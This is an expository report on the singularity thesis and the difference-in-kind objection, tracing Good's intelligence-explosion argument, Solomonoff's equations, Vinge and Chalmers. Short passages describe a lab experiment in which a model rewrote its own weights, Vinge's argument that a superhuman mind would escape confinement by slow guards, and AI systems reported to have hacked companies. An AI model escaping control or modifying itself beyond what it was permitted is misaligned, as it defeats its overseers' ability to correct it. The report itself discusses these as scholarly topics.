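# The singularity thesis and the objection that human and machine thinking differ in kind

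## What the thesis claims and what the objection denies

The singularity thesis is that machines will surpass human intelligence and that a rapid, self-reinforcing growth of intelligence will follow. The argument is that people design computers and programs by thinking, so machines that think better than people will also design better. They will build machines better than any that people could have built, and those machines will be better designers still. No step in this cycle requires a human. After enough rounds, human intelligence will be far behind and unable to catch up.

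The claim that a machine can out-think a person assumes that both think, and in senses close enough to compare. The difference-in-kind objection denies this assumption. Critics point out that a computer can work through a problem in isolation from the world, needing only a supply of power, and that an operator can halt it halfway and restart it a year later with the same result. People think in a body, among other people and with constant interruptions, and nobody can pause a person's train of thought and later resume it where it stopped. On this view, human and machine cognition are different sorts of process, so ranking one above the other is confused. Different authors emphasize different contrasts, and accepting one does not require accepting the others.

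### Three meanings of "singularity"

Some people use "singularity" to mean that computers and other technologies improve at an increasing rate until change comes too fast to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized this version and predicted human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence by about 2045. Others, following the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, mean a point beyond which prediction fails because minds unlike ours would be shaping events. A third meaning is the intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's name for a loop in which machines design better machines. This report is about the third meaning because it is the one that depends on what machines can do when they take over a particular kind of intellectual work.

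The meanings of "singularity" are harder to reconcile than popular accounts suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in 2007 that anyone who extrapolates a smooth curve decades ahead is predicting the period that Vinge thought unpredictable.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, written after several years of collecting essays from both camps, Eden (2016) takes the more conciliatory view that all careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Superintelligence means intelligence so far beyond the human that measures such as IQ become meaningless. Acceleration is rising growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computations per dollar or economic output, though authors differ widely over which. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which Eden compares to the event horizon of a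 black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer sees nothing.

The marks do not weigh the same in each meaning. Kurzweil's curve is mostly acceleration, and Vinge's horizon is mostly discontinuity. An intelligence explosion needs all three, with superintelligence as the product of the loop, acceleration as its manner of working, and discontinuity as its effect on everyone else. It is also possible to hold some marks and drop others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, Eden notes, accepts superintelligence and acceleration but sees no discontinuity: on a cosmic scale, machines smarter than people would be one more step in a long series of increasingly complex systems. (The third mark runs together two things that can come apart, incidentally. An asteroid on a known orbit would be a turning point that everybody saw coming.)

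According to the same work, a singularity might come from artificial intelligence or from people who amplify their own intelligence by merging with technology. The difference-in-kind objection applies much less to the second scenario, because an amplified person began as a human thinker.

### Turing machines, language models and agents

The objection is about computers in general. Alan Turing described the general idea of a computer in 1936, in the form now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what to write in the square, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next.

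Here is a complete machine for adding one to a binary number. The head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves one square left and stays in the same state. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two 1s to 0s, then changes the next digit from 0 to 1 and halts, leaving 1100 (twelve).

In every Turing machine, as in this one, the next step depends only on the present state and the symbol under the head, so a full record of the tape, the head's position and the state determines everything that follows. The rules also don't specify how long a step takes, so the answer is the same whether a step takes a nanosecond or a century. Turing argued that a machine of this type could carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules with pencil and paper, and that a single "universal" machine could imitate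 any other if someone wrote the other machine's rule table on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal machines in this sense, except that their memory is limited.

A language model is a particular program for such a computer. It is a large network of simple units, and each connection between units carries a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The input is text cut into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. From the tokens so far, $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

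$$p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Current models usually write out their working by the same procedure before they give an answer. Each new token adds another $x$ but doesn't change $\theta$, which was set in training.

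An agent is a language model in a loop. Some of the text the model produces is a command to other software. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on simulated bank customer service. A second model played the customer, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents and read and change a database. A task counted as a success if the database ended in the correct state. An agent is therefore less isolated than a Turing machine adding one to a number, because new symbols keep arriving from outside while it runs.

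### Whether models learn while in use

People learn as they work. The models in service in late 2026 normally do not, if learning means a change in their weights. Tablan and colleagues describe agents whose weights are fixed at release and updated rarely or never. Praise in a chat session does not alter a model, and an agent that works out a difficult request today starts from nothing if it gets the same request tomorrow. The practice of fixing the weights is older than language models. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on agents trained by reward, developers have typically stopped the learning at deployment, as they did in the 1990s when the backgammon program TD-Gammon went to compete.

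There are practical reasons for this. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Another is that changing a model's weights invalidates its approvals. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that between release and retirement, a model collects benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of weights.

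Models can also learn without changing their weights. Within a session, a model can use whatever its text already contains, and some optimists think this may be enough, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asks why anyone would need to change the weights if a model could hold six months of job experience in its working text. An agent can also keep notes. In the bank experiment, it wrote down a rule after each episode and could search its rules later. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% over four attempts at each task. This is a real gain, but the test favored the memory system because the same tasks were repeated, and the authors work for the company that makes the system.

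In the most interesting exception, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers to mathematics problems, and a few trial runs of itself. They blocked the usual training methods, so every new weight value had to come from the model's own written reasoning. Its best edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. However, the model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Of the smaller models in the same family, one made no edit and two broke themselves. Much of the task was to fix one fault, answers that ran on until they hit the length limit. The result shows what is possible in a laboratory, and ordinary deployed models do not rewrite their own weights.

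None of this settles much about an intelligence explosion. In Good's loop, each machine helps to design its successor, and a machine could do that even if its weights never changed after release.

### The claims of 2026

As of December 2026, the best AI systems are very capable. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours. In late November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, takes this proof, among other results, as a sign that the singularity has begun. Elon Musk posted on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity", and in a podcast released three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We’re now, like, in the singularity"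 (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Among the skeptics, the technology executive Robert Szczerba, cited in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, grants that AI is advancing unusually fast but finds "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control."

Much of this quarrel is about what "singularity" means. According to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’ as other tech*, Altman describes progress along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, so progress speeds up without a sudden break. An exponential curve has no special point anyway, because any stretch looks like any other once the axis is rescaled. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk cited AI systems that had hacked outside companies and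 solved open problems in mathematics. Those are evidence of ability, which is only part of what Good had in mind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closer to Good's idea in October, when he said "The singularity is here" and described a loop in which better AI speeds up discoveries that make better AI possible, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Clark also said that the technology was still under human control.

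In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes through definitions of the singularity and argues that none has been met, because people can still switch the systems off, nobody has merged with a machine, and the future has not become impossible to foresee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure that anyone would notice the transition. He thinks it might be like falling into a black hole, where a traveler crosses the event horizon without feeling anything.

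Bostrom's comparison suits the horizon meaning better than the explosion meaning. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observes that we can in principle check whether a machine is improving its successor without people directing the work. Bostrom thinks current systems show "first stirrings" of such self-improvement but lack continual learning, so that using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". On 23 November, Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, still treated whether full self-improvement would arrive in 2027 as an open debate. The writer Ramez Naam sees no acceleration so far, while the evaluation group METR credits AI with most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic.

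### The strong form and the weak form of the objection

In its strong form, the objection is that machines do not think at all. A different process produces output similar to that of thinking, so "out-think" is the wrong verb. Defenders of the thesis can reply that they use "think" in a functional sense, which covers anything that does what thinking does, such as solving problems, whatever the inner process. They can even give up the word. If programs that do not think produced better chips and better training methods year after year, human designers would still fall behind. The strong form therefore undermines the thesis only if one adds the claim that work of this quality requires real thought. That claim is a forecast about performance, and the results of 2026 count against it, at least in mathematics.

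The weak form of the objection is that machines do think, in some sense, but there is no single scale on which they could pass us. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney write in their answer to the summer's claims, which The Week also cites, that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing." AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. A machine may therefore keep improving at its own kind of work without ever out-thinking a person.

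The weak form of the objection is harder to answer. Defenders of the thesis partly concede it, since Eden's definition places superintelligence at the point where a common measure of human and machine intelligence no longer applies. But an intelligence explosion only requires machines to surpass humans at designing machines. The weak form therefore rules out an explosion only if machines lack abilities needed for that design work, and a list of odd failures is not enough to show that they do.

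The weak form is also easy to confuse with a doubt that many engineers have. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that some leading researchers suspect human minds contain a basic ingredient of intelligence that no amount of text and computing power will reproduce in today's language models. Several have left large AI companies to build something different, so they evidently believe that some machine could have this ingredient. The difference-in-kind objection, if it is right, applies to their machines as well.

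The contrasts from the beginning can serve either form, but their terms need slightly more precise definitions. Isolation is carrying out a process with little or no exchange with the world or other minds while it runs. Environmental coupling is continuous two-way influence between a thinker and its surroundings. Interruption can mean stopping a process and resuming it later, as when a laptop sleeps, or an outside event breaking in, as when a telephone rings. An argument that starts with one of these meanings can easily end with the other.

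## The argument as Good and Vinge made it

Turing (1951) predicted in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that machine thinking would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He gave the paper as a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a second warning from the same year, in which Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and that we would "feel greatly humbled" even if we kept control by turning off the power at strategic moments.

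Turing could rank machine thinking above human thinking because he had already defined "thinking", in a 1950 article, as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would. On that definition, only the answers can be compared. He mentioned the power switch as a means of control and drew no conclusion from it about whether the machine really thinks. Neither his ranking nor his remark about the switch explains why progress should speed up once machines are ahead.

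The word "singularity" came from a different conversation. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, recalls a talk about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to lead toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as $1/x$ does at $x=0$. Ulam gives the matter one sentence, and nothing in it concerns machine intelligence. (He also remembers von Neumann as a forecaster: mostly right about the events that led to the Second World War, and wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately after it.)

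### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good supplied the mechanism, a loop in which machines design better machines. The filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, and that the two talked there about intelligent machines. Good (1959) already described the loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that people can set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that at that point an "explosion" will occur.

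In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might get to such a machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent on humans. Good inferred that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good proposed letting it improve itself, for example by growing. By "explosive" he meant only that science would advance far faster than it ever had.

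The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs to three sentences, which make five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
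4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 is stronger than it looks. Suppose people have built the best machine they can. If that machine is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than any they could build, and therefore better than itself. If its successor is also a better designer, the same reasoning applies again.

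Step 4 doesn't follow from this, because machines can keep improving without ever passing a fixed limit. If the first machine scores 100 on some measure and the later gains are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, every machine beats the one before and none ever reaches 200. Good needs a further premise about the size of the gains, but he writes "unquestionably" instead of stating one. The philosopher David Chalmers later included such a premise in his version of the argument.

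The definition also compares the machine with only one person at a time, "any man however clever". People design machines in large groups, with factories and suppliers, so a machine might surpass every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than a chip company. The obvious fix is to assume many copies of the machine, as Solomonoff's version of the argument does.

### Whether the definition needs a shared inner process

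Good's definition compares activities, and people can compare most activities by their results. A crane surpasses a weightlifter at lifting although it has no muscles. One can compare two computer designers by how fast their computers run, how much they cost, and how much they learn from the same data, without considering how the designers arrived at their designs.

A critic could answer that some intellectual activities depend partly on how the thinking is done. If understanding a proof means having a certain kind of insight, then a machine without that insight does not surpass anyone at understanding proofs, however many it writes, so it doesn't meet a definition that covers "all" intellectual activities. But Good does not use "all" after step 1. The rest of the argument requires only that the machine surpass people at designing machines, so he could drop understanding from the definition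 and still argue for an intelligence explosion.

Good's definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either. One can check each activity with a different measure, which considerably weakens Riemer and Peter's objection that no such scale exists. This does make the standard very demanding, because a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at something any child can do is not ultraintelligent.

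Good's other remarks suggest that he used mental words in a functional sense throughout. In the 1962 essay he considers the objection that nobody can properly motivate a machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replies that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and adds that machines might feel pleasure and pain. In a note, he says we would tend to credit a machine with judgment when it made a decision whose logic its designers did not fully understand. Whether we credit a machine with judgment would then depend partly on how well its designers understand it.

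An editor of the volume added a brief version of the difference-in-kind objection in brackets at the end of the same essay. The editor wrote that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they get clues from experiences "that are not translatable into machine language." The example was psychical research, which makes the point less persuasive today. Still, the objection has the form it would need to be damaging, since it names an ability that machines might lack and a kind of work that might require it.

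Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and so resemble a brain. Ultraintelligent machines would then design later ones, and he declined to guess what principles those would use. It would not weaken his argument if they worked nothing like a brain.

### Good's optimism

Quotations of Good's argument often omit the proviso about docility. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for instance, stops just before it. Barrat adds that writers also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The two omitted parts make Good's position stranger than the usual extract suggests. People need the machine to survive, they may not know how to control it, and Good hoped that the machine itself would tell them.

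Much else in the paper is hopeful. Good expected the machines to create social problems but thought they might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men." People would fear and respect the machines, and perhaps love them. Good also responded to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had argued that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical but thought it fairly probable that one built "at double the cost" could be ultraintelligent.

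That reply assumes that intelligence rises readily with spending. Good knew that it might not. In 1962 he had wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into unsolvable problems of organization and become "mentally unbalanced", just as a business can be too large. This would explain why people are not cleverer, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a person with a much bigger head would be top-heavy.

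Good later changed his mind about the outcome. In 1998, in biographical notes for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. He had already written in 1959 that the result might be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so this was not the complete reversal that Barrat describes. The change doesn't affect the five steps, because Good still expected the machines to surpass people and had lost confidence only in their docility.

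### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, described the loop with equations. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) separates several milestones that Good's definition combines. They include, in order, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, a machine about as good as one person at solving problems in its field, a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and finally a machine with many times that capacity.

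Earlier attempts to reach the self-improvement milestone had gone poorly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several areas, but Lenat could not get it to find good rules of thumb for itself.

Solomonoff's model starts when people can afford enough machines to match the human community. Let $c$ be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with $c=1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let $R$ be the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then:

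$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac$$

The left-hand equation means that the community grows as fast as money buys new members. The right-hand one means that the more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff sets $A=(\ln 2)/4\approx 0.173$, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years, about the rate he saw in 1985. Dividing one equation by the other gives $dx/dc=Ac/R$. Integrating that and putting the result back gives a single equation:

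$$\frac{dc}{dt}=R+\frac{A}{2}\left(c^2-1\right)$$

The $c^2$ makes growth faster than exponential. In exponential growth, a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast, so every doubling takes equally long. Here, once $c$ is large, a community twice as large grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last, and $c$ reaches infinity on a definite date. If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price ($R=1$), Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop and little from the money.

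Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. The weak point was the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 in about 11 years. He thought this would be enough to give people the equivalent of relativity, the automobile, quantum mechanics, space travel and the digital computer in a single year.

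In his afterthoughts to the paper, he counted communication as an advantage machines would have over people. Human scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, which carry very little information, whereas the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to each other "in all conceivable detail." Good had made nearly the same point about committees in 1962. So both men expected machines to think in less isolation from one another than people do.

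### The speed explosion

A simpler version of the runaway concerns only how fast machines compute. Suppose that machine researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that they themselves run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, the next into six months, and so on:

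$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=\frac{2}{1-\tfrac12}=4 \text{ years}$$

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. Unlike the exponential curve that Altman describes, this one has a special point, the end of the four years, as speed grows without limit before then.

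The sum assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. Hard problems are seldom so obliging, since people tend to find the easy improvements first. The total depends heavily on how fast the work grows:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Calendar years for successive doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2, 1, 0.5, … | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125, … | 8 years |
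| twice as much | 2, 2, 2, … | no limit |
| three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, … | no limit |

When the work exactly doubles each time, the explosion turns into ordinary exponential growth, and when it grows any faster, progress slows down.

The sum also assumes that only thinking takes time. Suppose that after each round of design a factory needs six months to make the new chips, however fast the designers think. The intervals become 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, approaching half a year but never falling below it. Speeds would still double about every six months, but they would never become infinite. Physical limits on computing would stop the series anyway. But a defender of the thesis doesn't need infinite speed and could be content with ten doublings.

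The doublings increase speed, but Good did not think speed was enough. He expected electronic components to pulse perhaps a million times as fast as the brain, yet still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

### Vinge's four routes and the wall across the future

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up". People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Biology might be used to improve the human intellect directly. The last three involve people, so the difference-in-kind objection applies mainly to the first. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier, because evolution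 has already solved the hardest problems.

Vinge's talk of machines waking up leaves his argument more open than Good's to the objection that machines cannot think as humans do. He grants that there might never be a singularity if the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle are right in their arguments against machine minds. He could have granted less if he had used Good's definition, since a machine without a mind might still design good chips.

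Vinge also added the claim that people cannot foresee what comes after the singularity. He describes it as a point where "our old models must be discarded", and says science-fiction writers had already begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Good had made no such claim, and had predicted overpopulation and unemployment. Vinge makes predictions too. He expects that attempts to confine superhuman machines would fail, and that such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves. His claim is therefore best read as meaning that prediction becomes harder, not impossible.

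### Thinking as simulation

Vinge thinks the best analogy is with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, and in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator". Thicker fur, for example, is tested when some animals grow it and either survive or die. People can "internalize the world" and run what-ifs in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argues that computers will run these simulations much faster still, so the change will be as radical as the one that separated people from the lower animals.

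The two changes in this analogy are quite different, however. The move from selection to thought let trials take place in the head, so a person can imagine a bridge falling down without building it. The move from human thought to machine thought, as Vinge describes it, speeds up only the part of the work that was already done in the head. If a new engine takes ten days of thought and ninety days of building and testing, thinking a million times faster cuts the project from a hundred days to about ninety.

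A simulation can also be wrong, whereas natural selection tests animals in the real world. An engineer who runs what-ifs on a mistaken model gets wrong answers, and a faster computer produces them sooner. Someone has to build the model from observations and correct it with more of them. How much this matters depends on the field. Mathematics doesn't require observing the world, so a system can get very far by calculation alone, as OpenAI's agents did with their Millennium Prize problem. For a new drug or chipmaking process, the model is incomplete, so some trials have to take place in the real world.

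The objection also denies Vinge's starting point, that people internalize the world and then work on the copy. His analogy takes this claim about human cognition for granted, but the claim is false if people think by constant exchange with their surroundings.

Vinge takes this picture to its extreme in his argument against confinement. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with little data from outside, by guards who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner would find a way out. Those years would be short for the guards, since a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. But a guard who takes a minute to type a reply keeps the prisoner waiting almost two years. Vinge is confident that the prisoner could escape by thinking, even with almost no help from the world.

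Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", and he doesn't think it is the important kind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight, and he evidently expects the answer no. That counts against his own analogy, in which he predicted a change as great as the rise of humanity from faster simulation alone. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better mind, and he admits that he finds it hard to say what that would be like.

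The dog example also poses a problem for the difference-in-kind objection. Dogs and people differ in more than speed, yet most of us readily say that people out-think dogs, at least at designing things, if not at tracking a scent. A difference in kind between two minds does not by itself prevent one from far surpassing the other.

### The forecasts and what happened

Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1965 he more cautiously thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but the century ended without any machine that came near his definition. He gave no reasoning for his 1962 guess, but he based his estimate of the cost on the number of parts in the human cortex, which has some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each. He added that this estimate might be too high, since electronic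 components would one day run about a million times as fast as neurons. Counting parts helps estimate how much hardware might be needed, but not how long people will take to learn what to do with it.

In the same essay, Good described what machines would be like if he was wrong and their intelligence had a ceiling. They would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the language models of the early 2020s well. Good called it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

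Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates partly because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. No such intelligence appeared before 2005, and as of December 2026 about four years remain before his later date. Whether it has appeared since 2005 depends on the standard. Machines have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which is greater-than-human intelligence of some sort. But they do not yet surpass people in every intellectual activity, which Good's definition requires.

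Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware progress would level off from the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. Machines would be very powerful by then, but nothing would ever "wake up".

Solomonoff's predicted date has not passed either. In 1985 he put the hardware for one human brain at ten million dollars, so ten thousand of them would have cost a hundred billion. With costs halving every four years, the price would fall to a hundred million by 2025. With spending of ten million dollars a year, the infinity would follow about 11 years later, around 2036. The timetable depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he called the critical bottleneck and thought might take from one to fifty years.

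A missed date weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the argument is only that an explosion follows if people build a certain sort of machine. The forecasts were guesses about when people would build it, and Good could be wrong by twenty-five years, or sixty, without any of his five steps being false. It would count against him if a machine plainly designed better machines than people can and no great acceleration followed.

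## Chalmers's version of the argument, premise by premise

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) adds a premise about the size of the gains, which Good's argument lacked, and names it. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to lay the argument out so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which step is false. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, ran a symposium of 26 commentaries by philosophers, AI researchers and others. Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, about fifteen of the commentators favored the idea of a singularity or at least discussed it sympathetically, and ten were skeptical, seven of them wholeheartedly.

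### The terms

By "AI" Chalmers means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (The symposium's editor, Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, makes it an ant.) The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
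2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers calls the three premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows several centuries. He chose loose limits to be safe. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100.

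The argument's time limits matter, even though they are this loose. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that scores have risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but nowhere near AI++.

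A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war and a decision to stop would both be defeaters. The definition has to be narrow, because if "defeater" covered anything that might prevent a singularity, the argument would show only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. So if a machine isn't clever enough to design a better one, that doesn't count as a defeater, and one of the premises is false. Chalmers admits that some cases are unclear. For example, a shortage of resources might keep a machine from using its capacity, or might mean that it never had the capacity.

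### Whether there will be AI

The main support for the equivalence premise is the emulation argument. The brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behavior. A system that behaves roughly as a human does is AI. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI. Chalmers thinks the brain is a machine because every other organ appears to be one, and he thinks people could emulate it because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes.

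This argument somewhat weakens the difference-in-kind objection. An emulated brain would be a computer program that an operator could halt and restart like any other, but its processes would follow those of a human brain. So if emulation is possible, the fact that an operator can pause a system doesn't by itself show that it thinks differently from a person.

Several philosophers and scientists would reject the argument. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus holds that the brain does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer program, or a computer program at all. Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain may be a mechanical system of some sort, and people could then build other systems that use the same processes. The remaining objection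 is that the brain isn't mechanical, perhaps because a nonphysical mind acts on it. Chalmers is a milder sort of dualist about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this stronger view but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

In the symposium, the neuroscientist Greenfield (2012) offered "reality checks" in *The singularity*. One was that neurons constantly adapt, so they are not fixed parts that an engineer could copy one by one. Chalmers answered that a simulation can include the adaptation and the chemistry behind it. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could emulate something so complex in the time allowed. Chalmers guessed that people could simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain, and a further one for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants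 estimates" were not science.

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But one success may be weak evidence about how hard the task is. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had evolved. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in the symposium and thought that separate cases, such as the intelligence of octopuses, gave some evidence that the task is not so hard. Chalmers was sympathetic to their treatment, but he took the problem seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

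The powerful systems of 2026 came from machine learning, which Chalmers also lists as a possible route, rather than from emulation or artificial evolution. That doesn't hurt his case, since the arguments from emulation and evolution were meant to show that AI is attainable somehow. It is harder to say whether the equivalence premise has already come true, because today's models are so uneven in ability and his definition of AI assumes a single measure that would settle the question.

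### From AI to AI+

The extension premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because people have no obvious way to improve it that would produce more intelligent children. Writing a program is extendible, because people can improve almost every program. So is machine learning, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

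Emulation is the method that best supports the equivalence premise, but it is a poor one for the extension premise. Past a certain point, a more accurate emulation of a brain still has only that brain's intelligence. Chalmers responds that emulated researchers, running on fast hardware and in large clusters, would help to find a method that is extendible. Machine learning doesn't have this problem, and developers have made each generation of language models better largely by improving and scaling up their training.

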